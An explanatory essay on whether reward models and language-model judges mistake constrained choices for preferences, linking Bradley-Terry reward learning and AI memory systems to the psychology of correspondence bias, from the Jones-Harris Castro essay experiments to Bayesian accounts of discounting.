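# Do Reward Models and Language Model Judges Mistake Constrained Choices for Preferences?

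## What would it mean for an automated judge to mistake a forced choice for a preference?

Correspondence bias is the tendency to attribute behaviour to a lasting attitude or trait when the person's circumstances already explain it. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s. AI systems could make the same error, because many of them infer what people want from records of what people did. For example, suppose Mara buys a decaf coffee every morning from the kiosk in the clinic where she works, which sells nothing else. An AI assistant with access to her purchases concludes that she prefers decaf. When a colleague later asks it to order Mara a coffee from a café with a full menu, it orders decaf.

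The note may be true, since plenty of people like decaf, but the assistant can't infer it from Mara's receipts. She would have left the same receipts if she much preferred regular coffee and settled for what was there. Her purchases show that she would rather have decaf than go without on those mornings, but not whether she prefers it to regular, because the kiosk never offered her both.

### From comparisons to scores

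A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or compares outputs or behaviour. The two widely used kinds are reward models and language model judges. To build a reward model, developers show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. Records of these choices are called preference data. Developers use them to train the reward model to give any reply a score for how much people would prefer it. They then train a chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

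A language model judge is a general language model prompted to grade. Judges compare two items, give a score or write a critique against a rubric, according to *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), and the material may come from people or machines. The term overlaps with "reward model" in the literature. Wu's (2025) survey, *Sailing by the Stars*, classes judges as "generative" reward models, which answer in words, while "scalar" ones return a number. Anyone can ask a judge what Mara values and get a sentence back. A scalar reward model only scores the text it receives, so an assumption about Mara would show indirectly, for instance in a higher score for the reply that orders decaf than for the reply that asks her first.

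The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal to the difference of their scores:

$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = r_i - r_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Suppose Mara spends 20 holiday mornings at a café that sells both regular and decaf coffee, and she picks regular on 15 of them. Her odds of picking regular are three to one, so the best-fitting scores put regular above decaf by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit, and so do 6.10 and 5, because the formula uses only the difference. A difference of 1.10 gives a probability of 0.75 that she picks regular.

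Reward models are fitted the same way, with replies in place of drinks. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. Developers take a language model and attach a small output layer that returns a single number. They score the prompt with the chosen reply and again with the rejected reply, then penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded choice. If the model scores the chosen reply 1.10 higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.29; if it scores the chosen reply 1.10 lower, the penalty is 1.39. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. The calculation takes into account which reply the annotator picked, but not why.

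The formula is at bottom a theory of someone choosing. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a chooser who perceives the worth of each option plus some random noise and takes whichever looks better; if the noise has a particular shape, the Bradley-Terry curve follows. Related models cover longer menus. In the simplest version, the chance of picking an option is $e^{r}$ for that option divided by the sum of the same quantity over everything on the menu. Zeng and colleagues name a limitation here: learning rewards from observed choices in this way assumes complete information about the menu. At the kiosk Mara can buy decaf or buy nothing, which gives

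$$P(\text{decaf}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{decaf}}}}{e^{r_{\text{decaf}}}+e^{r_{\text{nothing}}}}$$

The score of regular coffee does not appear, so even a thousand kiosk mornings, entered correctly, would not change the gap between regular and decaf estimated from the café mornings.

### Dispositions, constraints and discounting

Attribution research, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour, has terms for the parts of this example. A disposition is a person's lasting attitude, trait, value or preference. A constraint is anything outside a person's wishes that makes one choice more likely, such as an order, a price or a missing option. The choice set is the set of options the person had when choosing.

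In *The Correspondence Bias*, Gilbert and Malone (1995) complain that researchers treat two different kinds of constraint as one. The kiosk's menu removes regular coffee as an option, whatever Mara thinks about it. A price or an order leaves the option in place but gives her a reason to avoid it. If the kiosk sold regular coffee at four times the price, or if her doctor had told her to cut down on caffeine, she could still buy it. In such cases, her choice depends on the situation as she sees it. If Mara misread the board and believed that regular cost four times as much, an observer who knew the real price would draw the wrong conclusion from her choice of decaf.

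Discounting means treating a behaviour as weaker evidence of disposition because a constraint also explains it. Gilbert and Malone give the example of a balloon that rises on a windy day. It may hold helium, but the wind would have lifted it anyway. Someone who discounts too little shows correspondence bias: they infer, more strongly than the known constraints warrant, that a person's disposition matches their behaviour. Edward Jones and Victor Harris observed this bias in 1967, when readers of essays on Fidel Castro inferred that the writers held the positions a debate coach had assigned them.

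That definition applies only when the evaluator knows about the constraint. An assistant that has only a list of purchases cannot tell what the kiosk stocks. Its note about Mara comes from a gap in the records, and supplying the menu would fix it. If the menu is already in the assistant's notes and it still records that Mara prefers decaf to regular, the inference is at fault. Gilbert and Malone use the term more broadly and count unawareness of the situation as a cause of the bias, possibly the main one. The narrower usage is more useful for machines because better records would fix ignorance but would not help an evaluator that has the facts and fails to use them.

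Many writers use "fundamental attribution error" as a synonym for correspondence bias. The phrase comes from Lee Ross, who proposed in 1977 that the bias arises because people generally underestimate the power of situations. Gilbert and Malone count this as one of four causes. An observer can also be unaware of the situation, see the behaviour as more extreme than it was, or form a first impression and correct it too little. Gilbert and Malone add that underestimating situations should also make observers infer too little from some behaviour. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks. Observers wrongly expect most people to defy the experimenter, so they infer too much from the obedience of those who complied and too little from the refusal of the minority.

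Bertram Gawronski goes further in *Theory-based bias correction in dispositional inference* (2004). He accepts that the bias exists, traces it to several processes, and finds no evidence that it arises from a belief that situations matter little. This distinction matters when the observer is a language model. A judge could correctly state that anyone who buys coffee at that kiosk will get decaf, then conclude that Mara prefers it. That would be correspondence bias without the fundamental attribution error, and we would miss it if we only asked the model how much situations influence people.

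### Two places where the mistake can enter

Suppose a judge is given a description of Mara's mornings, including the kiosk's menu, and asked which coffee she likes. If it answers "decaf" with any confidence, it has treated her choice as evidence of a preference even though the menu shows that her options were limited. It could make this error even if every label in its training data came from someone who chose freely.

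Now suppose nobody asks about Mara, but her purchases enter a training set as wins for decaf over regular. A reward model that fits those records will score decaf too high, even though it applies the Bradley-Terry rule correctly. The records don't describe her situation, so the model had no description to misjudge. The people who supplied the training choices were constrained, but the data record their choices as free comparisons.

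A researcher who suspects misreading can alter the description and see whether the judgement changes. If the records are bad, the researcher needs to investigate how the choices arose and which options were missing. Each fault can also lead to the other. When a judge labels training data, its misreadings become records that the next model learns from.

Both faults differ from a mistake about blame. Gilbert and Malone open with two nephews who each break a crystal vase. Their aunt reprimands the one who did it by accident and harshly punishes the one who did it on purpose. In judgements like hers, constraints serve as excuses, and an observer can accept the excuse and still misjudge the person's disposition. Mara's manager may not blame her for bringing only decaf to a staff meeting, since the kiosk had nothing else, but may still conclude that she likes it. So a judge's leniency towards people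 under pressure doesn't show that it discounts constrained choices as evidence of preference.

Judging the quality of a response is even less like Mara's case. Under the prompt that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, the judge decides which assistant better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, weighing factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The prompt contains no question about what anyone values. The evidence for judges' well-documented faults, such as favouring longer answers or answers in a certain position, comes mostly from this kind of work and has little bearing on Mara's case.

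### Where models infer what people value

One use of an automated judge is to label training data. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. A language model summarised each user's latent preferences in a short text called a "persona". For each request, the researchers sampled 64 replies and had a reward model score them using the persona. They labelled the highest-scoring reply "chosen" and the lowest-scoring "rejected", and used the pair for training. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5 per cent were classified as preferring serious, formal and professional replies and 4.9 per cent as preferring casual ones.

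Some of that formality could reflect a constraint rather than a preference. A person who drafts letters for an employer may ask for a formal tone only because the employer wants it. A persona that lists this tone as a preference would wrongly extend it to questions about holidays. Jin and colleagues do observe that some users' needs vary by domain, with step-by-step reasoning for mathematics and quick takeaways for daily advice. Whether a persona separates such variation from actual preferences depends on how the summarising model interprets the chat log.

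Building user profiles is the use most like the kiosk example. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, separates explicit preferences, which users state directly, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour patterns or context. In *EpiPersona* (2026), a judge uses a user's past picks between two replies to predict the next one. Another prompt asks for the user's stable traits, including "values, opinions, or attitudes". Each past pick came from a choice set of two replies, and the user had to choose one even if neither was good.

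Commercial assistants do something similar. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through a user's past ChatGPT conversations and assembles a memory of "preferences, projects, and constraints". Its list of the forms a preference can take includes "personal preferences or constraints" as a single entry, with "I'm vegetarian" as the example. Combining the two is harmless when choosing a restaurant for tonight, because a vegetarian by conviction and a patient prescribed a vegetarian diet need the same menu. But the combined record doesn't show whether the person avoids meat by choice. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources for memory. An emailed receipt would show what Mara bought but not what the kiosk had for sale.

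In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem with memory systems, which is that existing ones store a disposition confirmed over many interactions in the same form as an incidental observation. They also note that a gift chosen for a friend reveals little about the giver's own taste. Their system attaches evidence, scope and status to every claim, so that a one-off order of oat milk stays tied to a single delivery. A scope of "clinic kiosk" would keep Mara's decaf out of the café order. But the system has no field for what else was on offer, and the claim could still read "prefers decaf".

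Evaluators also grade conduct, but the published examples fit less well. Lu and colleagues test their memory system on VitaBench 2.0, a set of 771 subtasks in which an AI agent uses tools to arrange deliveries, in-store purchases and travel. A language model scores the agent's whole run of actions against a rubric, but the score measures whether the agent did the job rather than what it values. *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (2026) is a closer fit because it examines whether one language model can infer another's preferences from its choices. Published cases of judges grading what people do are harder to find than cases of judges grading what people write.

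An automated judge can mistake a forced choice for a preference when it doesn't know which options an agent had. For example, a customer-service agent that has no tool for issuing refunds will pass every refund request to a human. A judge that sees only the transcript may attribute this to caution. If it also sees the list of tools, it has reason to withhold that judgment.

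## What did the essay experiments find in people?

An automated judge may fail to use an agent's list of tools even when it has the list, and people often fail to use similar information about what limited someone's choice. Psychologists usually test for this by giving people an essay, telling them that someone else chose which side the writer would argue, and asking what the writer really believes. *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) reports three experiments of this kind with psychology students at Duke University.

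They wanted to test a theory about when behaviour reveals an attitude, not to find a bias. According to the theory, which Jones had published with Keith Davis in 1965, a statement reveals most when the speaker chose freely and said something unexpected. Few people expected an American student in the 1960s to defend Fidel Castro. The theory therefore predicted that freedom of choice would make a large difference to what readers inferred from a pro-Castro essay and little difference for an anti-Castro one.

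### The Castro essays

In the first experiment, 51 students each read an exam answer of about 200 words on "Castro's Cuba", supposedly by a student at the University of North Carolina. The exam question appeared above the answer in one of three versions. In one, the writer had to defend Castro's Cuba, in another he had to criticise it, and in the third he could do either. When the side was assigned, the course instructor chose it, although popular accounts often describe a coin toss.

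Readers then estimated how far the writer would really agree with ten statements about Castro and Cuba. Their answers gave a total between 10, the most hostile to Castro, and 70, the most favourable. The average totals were as follows:

| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Instructor chose the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

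Readers took some account of the assignment, since it made their estimates less extreme. But they still placed a writer who had to defend Castro 21 points above one who had to criticise him. Dividing the gap under assignment by the gap under free choice gives the retained share, which measures how much of the inference survives the constraint:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{44.10-22.87}{59.62-17.38} = \frac{21.23}{42.24} \approx 0.50$$

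A retained share of 1 would mean the assignment didn't narrow the gap at all, and a share of 0 would mean readers inferred nothing from the side the writer took. The estimate is rough because there were so few readers, and anything from about 0.3 to 0.7 would fit the data. Even if readers kept half of the inference, that half wasn't necessarily all a mistake, because an unbiased reader might have kept some of it too.

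Perhaps few readers gave an estimate near the average of 44.10. Only ten people read the assigned pro-Castro essay, and their estimates had a variance of 147.65, compared with 8.92 to 17.55 in the other three groups. That is a standard deviation of about 12 points on the scale, compared with 3 or 4 elsewhere. Jones and Harris suggest that some readers went mainly by the essay, while others dismissed it almost entirely because it was assigned. For example, if four readers had put the writer at 60 and six had put him at 33.5, the average would also be 44.10 and the spread would be similar, but nobody would have discounted the essay by half.

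The results gave little support to the original prediction. Choice moved the estimates by about 16 points for the pro-Castro essay and 5 points for the anti-Castro essay, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant.

### Debaters and speakers

Some readers may have overlooked the exam question or doubted that an instructor would set it. The second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essay as the draft of an opening speech for a college debate, where people often argue for positions they don't hold. The experimenter said aloud whether the debater or the team's adviser had picked the side. Readers understood that a debater with an assigned side had little freedom. Those who saw the basic version of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated that freedom at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

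Participants still inferred the debater's opinion from the speech when the adviser chose the side. When the debater chose, the average estimates were 57.67 for the pro-Castro speech and 22.89 for the anti-Castro speech. When the adviser chose, they were 41.33 and 23.74. The gap between the speeches was therefore about half as large when the adviser chose, a retained share of 0.51. The prediction about unexpected opinions held this time, since choice moved the estimate by 16 points for the pro-Castro speech and by less than one point for the anti-Castro speech.

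Some readers had to write an essay on an assigned side before they judged the debater. This had no systematic effect on their estimates, though one might expect it to make the constraint harder to overlook. It may have changed how they reached those estimates. Among seven readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech who had written nothing, the estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the readers' own opinions of Castro. Among eight who had first written a pro-Castro essay, that correlation disappeared. Jones and Harris think that readers fall back on their own opinion when the speech and the assignment point to different conclusions, though they admit that correlations from such small groups are risky evidence.

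Other readers saw a speech that balanced arguments for and against Castro. They rated the debater at 33.00 if the adviser had ordered a defence of Castro, and at about 40 if the adviser had ordered an attack. So they did take the order into account, and inferred that a debater who fell short of it opposed the side he had to argue. But they used it less than one might expect. Debaters who chose to give the balanced speech also scored between 40 and 43, so readers didn't see a debater as more pro-Castro for giving it despite an order to attack. And they still rated a debater who gave the balanced speech when told to defend Castro as 9 points more favourable to Castro than one who attacked him as ordered.

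The third experiment changed the topic to racial segregation and replaced the essays with tape recordings. The 121 participants in the final analysis heard a student with a northern or southern accent give a speech for or against segregation. On the tape, an experimenter gave the speaker a list of ready-made arguments, so that a competent speech would be weaker evidence of the speaker's own views. The retained share was 0.57 for the northern speaker and 0.49 for the southern speaker.

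Listeners also predicted the speaker's answers on matters he never mentioned, such as trade unions and the powers of the federal government. For the northern speaker, the retained share was 0.69 on statements taken from the speech and 0.34 on these wider political questions. For the southern speaker, the shares were 0.57 and 0.39. The constrained speech therefore influenced listeners' beliefs about the speaker's general politics, but less than it influenced their beliefs about his views on the points in the speech.

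Jones and Harris considered whether the gap might reflect a reasonable inference. The assignment fixed the side but not the wording, and a writer who argues well for Castro may have some sympathy for him. They would have expected no gap if the speaker had read out a script under strong pressure. The list of arguments in the third experiment should have weakened this explanation, and the retained share stayed near one half. However, the speakers were free to ignore the list, so the explanation remains possible in a weaker form.

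### Quizzes, silent films and busy observers

Gilbert and Malone describe a later experiment that used a mock game show instead of essays, which Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz ran in 1977. Participants were arbitrarily made quizmasters or contestants, and the quizmasters wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge. The contestants missed most of them, as anyone would have, yet observers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter. This constraint is more like a missing item on a menu than an order, because contestants couldn't have answered however willing they were. Gilbert and Malone think that observers never fully saw how lopsided the game was, so it is weaker evidence than the Castro essays that people neglect constraints they know about.

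Snyder and Frankel's 1976 experiment, which Gilbert and Malone also describe, shows how knowing about a constraint can strengthen the inference. Participants watched a silent film of a woman in an interview, and the experimenters told them that the topic was either politics or sex. Viewers who learned the topic after the film made allowance for it and judged the woman less anxious by nature if she had been discussing sex. Those who learned it beforehand judged her more anxious by nature if the topic was sex.

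The likely reason is that they expected embarrassment and so saw more of it in her ambiguous behaviour. Suppose she shows 5 units of anxiety, and talking about sex accounts for 3 of them. A viewer who learns the topic afterwards subtracts 3 from 5 and attributes 2 units to her character. A viewer who expects a nervous woman may perceive 9 units, subtract the same 3, and attribute 6. Both viewers subtract the right amount, but the second overestimated her anxiety in the first place.

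Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) then tested what happens when observers are distracted, in *On Cognitive Busyness*. In their first experiment, 47 students watched seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. She looked anxious in five of them. Subtitles gave the topics of conversation. In those five clips, some viewers saw embarrassing topics, such as her sexual fantasies, and others saw mundane ones, such as world travel. Half of the viewers also had to memorise the topics.

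Viewers without the memory task took the topics into account. On a 13-point scale of how anxious the woman was by nature, they rated her 7.79 when the topics were embarrassing and 10.31 when they were mundane. Viewers with the memory task rated her 8.88 and 9.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Observers can evidently remember a constraint without allowing for it in their judgement, because the viewers with the memory task remembered the topics better than the others did, scoring 11.79 out of 14 on a recall test against 10.30. Among the viewers with the memory task who saw embarrassing topics, those who recalled the most tended to judge the woman the most anxious.

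The second experiment returned to assigned speeches, this time on abortion. The experimenter told listeners that he had picked the speaker's side at random, so they had no reason to suspect that a teacher had matched the speaker to the side. Half of the listeners also knew that they would soon have to write and deliver a speech on an assigned topic. Listeners who didn't expect to speak rated the speaker's support for legal abortion at 8.7 out of 13 after a speech in favour and 5.4 after a speech against. Those who expected to speak rated it at 10.6 and 4.2. The gap was 3.3 points in the first group and 6.4 in the second, although both groups remembered the speaker's side equally well and felt equally sure of their answers. The experiment had no free-choice group, so it doesn't give a retained share.

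### A replication in the Philippines

Nalipay (2017), in *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes*, repeated the first Castro experiment with 145 Filipino college students. The essays concerned the Reproductive Health Law, a contested measure that had passed four months earlier. The average estimates of the writer's attitude were 53.97 and 33.31 when the writer could choose a side, and 52.75 and 31.50 when the instructions assigned one. The assignment had no detectable effect, and the retained share was slightly above 1.

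| Experiment | Gap, free choice | Gap, assigned | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro exam answer, 1967 | 42.24 | 21.23 | 0.50 |
| Castro debate speech, 1967 | 34.78 | 17.59 | 0.51 |
| Segregation, northern speaker, 1967 | 52.41 | 29.77 | 0.57 |
| Segregation, southern speaker, 1967 | 51.92 | 25.28 | 0.49 |
| Reproductive Health Law, 2017 | 20.67 | 21.25 | 1.03 |

The gap under assignment was almost the same in the Philippines as in the first Castro experiment, about 21 points on scales with the same range. The share of the gap that remained under assignment doubled because the gap under free choice was half as wide, so the larger share doesn't show that the Filipino readers ignored the constraint while the Americans half heeded it. The wording may be one reason for the narrower free-choice gap. In 1967 the free-choice question invited an essay "either defending or criticizing" Castro's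 Cuba, while Nalipay's version asked for an essay "regarding" the law, in the manner of an opening statement in a debate. Readers could easily have supposed that a debater had been given a side, which would have made the free-choice essays look constrained too. The wide variance in the assigned unpopular cell didn't recur either, perhaps because most of these readers supported the law and neither position would have surprised them much.

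The comparison shows why a retained share should be reported with its two gaps. It can't settle whether culture matters, because that requires studies that give the same materials to people in different countries. Most of these experiments used undergraduates, but Nalipay cites a 2010 study by Bauman and Skitka that also found the bias in the general American population, to a lesser degree.

### Why people do it

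One explanation, which Jones offered in 1979 and Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) summarise, is that observers use the behaviour as an anchor, or starting point, and then adjust too little for the pressure of the situation. A reader of the assigned pro-Castro essay would start with an estimate near 60, lower it because of the instructor's question, and settle in the forties.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people stop correcting because correction takes attention. People first draw a trait from the behaviour, quickly and almost automatically, and then correct for the situation. A second task therefore disrupts the correction and leaves the first impression in place. Gilbert and colleagues also read the large variance in the first Castro experiment as a sign that some readers finished the correction and others didn't. They suppose that people with only one task still show the bias because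 they are partly thinking about something else, such as tomorrow's chemistry exam. That is harder to test, since it is true of nearly everyone. They also call the bias "inevitably very small", which is difficult to reconcile with a gap of 21 points on a scale that spans 60.

Krull found in 1993 that observers judge the situation before the trait when they set out to understand the situation rather than the person. They first decide that the topic must be stressful, then correct for the chance that the woman is nervous by nature. Under mental load, they skip the correction and blame the situation too much.

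Lee Ross's explanation, that people underestimate the power of situations, has some support. Gilbert and Malone cite Sherman, who in 1980 asked students whether they would write an essay against their own views if an experimenter requested it. Nearly three quarters said they wouldn't, but in actual experiments almost everyone agrees. Underestimating the pressure can't be the full explanation, though, because readers in the second Castro experiment had just written assigned essays themselves and were no better at allowing for the assignment. Listeners who were waiting to give an assigned speech on abortion were worse at it.

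People sometimes overestimate the power of a situation. In a 1958 experiment by Strickland, participants who closely supervised a worker credited his honest work too much to their supervision and too little to his honesty. Gilbert and Malone point out that social psychologists pick situations whose power will surprise people, so these experiments show that people can underestimate a situation's power, but not how often they do.

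In his 2004 review, Gawronski looks instead at how people use their theories about situations. Some people may have no such theory, or may lack the time or motivation to apply it. Others may set it aside because they think the behaviour is revealing under any circumstances, as many do with immoral acts or feats of skill. Some apply it in a way that strengthens the inference, like the viewers who expected an interview about sex to be embarrassing. This account covers more of the evidence than any single mechanism, but it predicts less. If Gilbert and Malone are right that several distinct errors have been given the same name, no single mechanism will explain every experiment.

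### What weakens the bias

If correction takes effort, people should correct more when they have a reason to make that effort. In 1985 Philip Tetlock found that accountability reduced the bias in an essay experiment. Expecting to justify their views made participants more sensitive to the pressures on the writer. People who prepare to defend a judgement examine the evidence more carefully and pay more attention to whatever doesn't fit. Making the information about the situation easier to process has also reduced the bias, particularly among the people most prone to it.

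Suspicion works differently, by giving observers another possible reason for the person's behaviour. Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller reported in 1990 that people drew weaker conclusions from behaviour when they suspected an ulterior motive. A student who praises a professor's favourite theory just before the grades come out gives observers reason to wonder what he really thinks, whereas an assignment gives no hint that the writer is hiding anything.

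Smaller influences include mood and recent instruction. Joseph Forgas found in 1998 that happy people inferred more about a writer's attitude from an unpopular essay the writer had no choice about, and sad people inferred less. In 2009, Riggio and Garcia showed students a video about the power of social circumstances, and the students then gave more weight to circumstances when they explained a character's bad day. That experiment measured explanations rather than inferred attitudes, so it is less directly relevant to the essay results.

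### Are the observers wrong?

None of these experiments compared readers' estimates with what the writers believed. In the segregation experiment no comparison was possible, because two men performed scripted parts. A reader who decides that an assigned writer agrees with his essay might be right. Random assignment provides an indirect check, because the writers assigned to each side have the same attitudes on average, but it can't show whether a particular estimate was accurate.

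In 1987, David Funder called laboratory errors "an indispensable tool" for studying how people judge. Gilbert and Malone name him among the psychologists who question whether departing from a rational standard in the laboratory harms people outside it. There is some evidence that it does. Nalipay cites 2017 work by Scopelliti and colleagues in which people more prone to the bias were also more likely to blame others for accidental harm and to believe coerced confessions.

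A related claim, the actor–observer asymmetry, has held up much less well than the essay results. In 1971 Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's behaviour by character, and textbooks repeated this for decades. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis pooled 170 tests of the claim and found an average difference close to zero, which fell to zero after correcting for possible publication bias. The predicted pattern appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones.

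Malle's result doesn't contradict the Castro findings, because the two lines of research measure different things. In actor–observer studies, people explain why something happened, and researchers record whether they cite the person or the circumstances. In essay studies, people judge the writer's attitude. A reader could cite the circumstances, saying that the writer defended Castro because the instructor told him to, and still rate the writer's attitude at 44.

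### Judging robots

People make the same inference about machines. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (2022) reports an experiment in which American adults watched a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana. The speaker was either a graduate student or Pepper, a humanoid robot programmed with the same words and similar gestures. The researchers told participants either that the speaker had chosen the position or that someone had assigned it. They excluded participants who opposed legalisation, so that the speech against it would be unpopular with everyone who remained, and analysed the answers of 231 people.

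On a scale from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it), participants rated the human speaker's view at 5.52 after the speech in favour and 3.89 after the speech against. They rated the robot's at 5.78 and 2.56, a gap about twice as wide, and felt surer of what the robot believed. As in the Philippines, assigning the position didn't measurably narrow the gap, even though participants knew it had been assigned.

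Participants viewed the robot more favorably when it had no choice of side. They rated its general qualities, such as likeability and trustworthiness, at 4.71, compared with 3.90 when it chose the unpopular side. Having no choice did not improve their ratings of the human. Even when the robot had no choice, participants still inferred its attitude from its speech.

This is harder to call an error when the speaker is a machine. A student who argues an assigned case may disagree with it, but a robot that recites a programmed speech may have no other opinions. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* raises the possibility that participants understood this, and treated the programming as the robot's disposition because they saw nothing else the word could refer to. The experiment didn't ask them what they meant by a robot's true attitude, so the results could reflect either this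 understanding or a stronger version of the bias.

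## How much should a constrained choice tell an unbiased observer?

When the Castro essays were assigned, readers still inferred about half as much about the writer's attitude as they did when the writer had chosen freely. To call that a bias, we need to know how much they should have inferred. Many psychologists have assumed that they should have inferred nothing. Gilbert and Malone state the rule behind this assumption: if a strong enough outside force encourages a behaviour, an observer shouldn't conclude that the person was disposed towards it.

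Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, object that this holds only for forces that fully determine the outcome. A bulb that stays dark during a power cut may still work, and a pro-Castro essay written at gunpoint in a Cuban prison doesn't show that its author supports Castro. An exam question is a weaker force, because a student who detests Castro might refuse to answer it as asked.

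### Bayes' rule for an assigned essay

In 1995 the psychologists Michael Morris and Richard Larrick used probability theory to work out how much discounting is correct. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, sets out the derivation. Let $A$ mean that the author holds the attitude, $E$ that the author wrote the essay, and $C$ that someone told the author to argue that side. By the definition of conditional probability,

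$$P(A \mid E, C) = \frac{P(A, E, C)}{P(E, C)} = \frac{P(A)\,P(C \mid A)\,P(E \mid A, C)}{P(C)\,P(E \mid C)}$$

and regrouping the terms gives

$$P(A \mid E, C) = P(A)\times\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(E \mid A, C)}{P(E \mid C)}$$

The first factor is the share of people who hold the attitude. The second compares how often those people receive this assignment with how often people in general do. The third compares how often they write the essay when assigned it with how often anyone assigned it does.

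Under full discounting, the observer's estimate stays at $P(A)$, as if they had never seen the essay. This requires both ratios to equal 1, unless they cancel. So whoever assigned the sides must have ignored the writers' attitudes, and people must be equally likely to write the assigned essay whether or not they agree with it.

Suppose that 20 per cent of 1,000 students support a cause, and an instructor tells all of them to write an essay defending it. Supporters comply 98 per cent of the time and opponents 70 per cent, so 196 supporters and 560 opponents write the essay. The chance that the author of an essay supports the cause is 196 out of 756, or about 26 per cent, which is only six points above the original 20 per cent.

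| Situation | Supporters who write in favour | Opponents who write in favour | Chance that the author is a supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 95% | 5% | 83% |
| Assigned, opponents less willing | 98% | 70% | 26% |
| Assigned, both equally willing | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Assigned, everyone complies | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The third row shows that a constraint can make an essay uninformative without being irresistible, as long as both groups comply at the same rate. The new odds are the starting odds of one to four multiplied by the ratio of the two compliance rates, which is 19 under free choice and 1.4 in the second row.

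The extra six points in the second row come from the students who refused. Only four of those 244 students support the cause, so a refusal lowers the estimate to under 2 per cent. A reader who has a student's essay knows that the student didn't refuse. Random assignment makes the two groups of writers alike when the instructor assigns the sides, but readers see only the essays of students who complied, and those groups may differ. If no one refuses, the groups stay alike, and any difference that readers see between them is an error.

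The assignment itself can also be evidence of what a writer believes. An instructor might assign the favourable side to 60 per cent of supporters and 40 per cent of opponents. Even if everyone complies, 120 supporters and 320 opponents write in favour, so someone who writes in favour has a 27 per cent chance of being a supporter. If a debate coach reverses those percentages so that students practise arguing against their own views, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Observers could make such inferences in the first Castro experiment because the course instructor chose the side and might have known what the student thought.

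Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, call a return to the starting figure "explaining away" and a drop below it "discounting", though many writers use the terms interchangeably. They list four factors that determine the correct adjustment in Morris and Larrick's analysis: how common the attitude is, how reliably a cause produces the behaviour, whether the causes occur independently, and how many other possible causes there are. The first three appear in the example.

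People don't always treat a possible cause as a reason to doubt another one. In an experiment in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Fischhoff and Shaklee, 1977), adding a second possible cause of an event didn't change how likely people thought the first was to have contributed. Their estimates fell only when they learned that the second cause had definitely contributed. An unbiased observer would usually lower the estimate somewhat in both cases.

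Morris and Larrick also repeated the Castro study and asked readers for the probabilities used in the rule, such as how likely an opponent of Castro would be to write a favourable essay if forced to. According to Walker and colleagues, the readers' conclusions about the author were consistent with the probabilities they had given. On average, the readers expected 85 per cent of people to comply with the instruction. Readers who think some people would refuse have a reason to infer something about the author's views from an assigned essay.

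### Half-hearted essays

The Castro readers rated attitudes on a scale, and an essay can be enthusiastic or grudging. Jennings therefore replaces the two groups with a range of attitudes from −4, strongly against, to 4, strongly in favour. An author's attitude is $a$, the position they must argue is $p$, and the strength of the pressure is $s$, which runs from 0 for no pressure to 1 for complete compulsion. The position of the essay should on average be

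$$a(1-s) + ps$$

Everyone writes what they are told under complete compulsion and what they think under no pressure. If $s$ is 0.5 and the request is for an essay at 2, an author whose attitude is −2 will aim for a neutral essay at 0, while an author whose attitude is 2 will aim for 2. Actual essays vary around these averages.

The observer infers the author's attitude from the essay, taking into account how common each attitude is. Jennings gives the following estimates for authors told to argue in favour at position 2. The estimates for authors told to argue against are the same with the signs reversed.

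| Pressure | Strong essay (position 3) | Weak essay |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, $s = 0.25$ | 2.78 | 0.56 (essay at 1) |
| Strong, $s = 0.75$ | 2.16 | −0.72 (essay at 1) |
| Strong, $s = 0.75$ | 2.16 | 0.72 (essay at 2) |

The negative number in the middle row means that an essay in favour implies an attitude against. Under strong pressure, a neutral author should produce an essay at 0.75 × 2, or 1.5. This essay is at 1, half a point lower. Only a quarter of the author's attitude carries into an essay written under that pressure, so an attitude of −2 would explain the gap. But the essay might be weak by chance, and extreme attitudes are rare, so the estimate is closer to neutral, at −0.72.

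Under weak pressure, a neutral author would write at only 0.5, so an essay at 1 is more favourable than expected and the estimate is positive. In the last row, the weak essay is less weak, at position 2. This is again above the 1.5 that a neutral author would write, so the reversal disappears.

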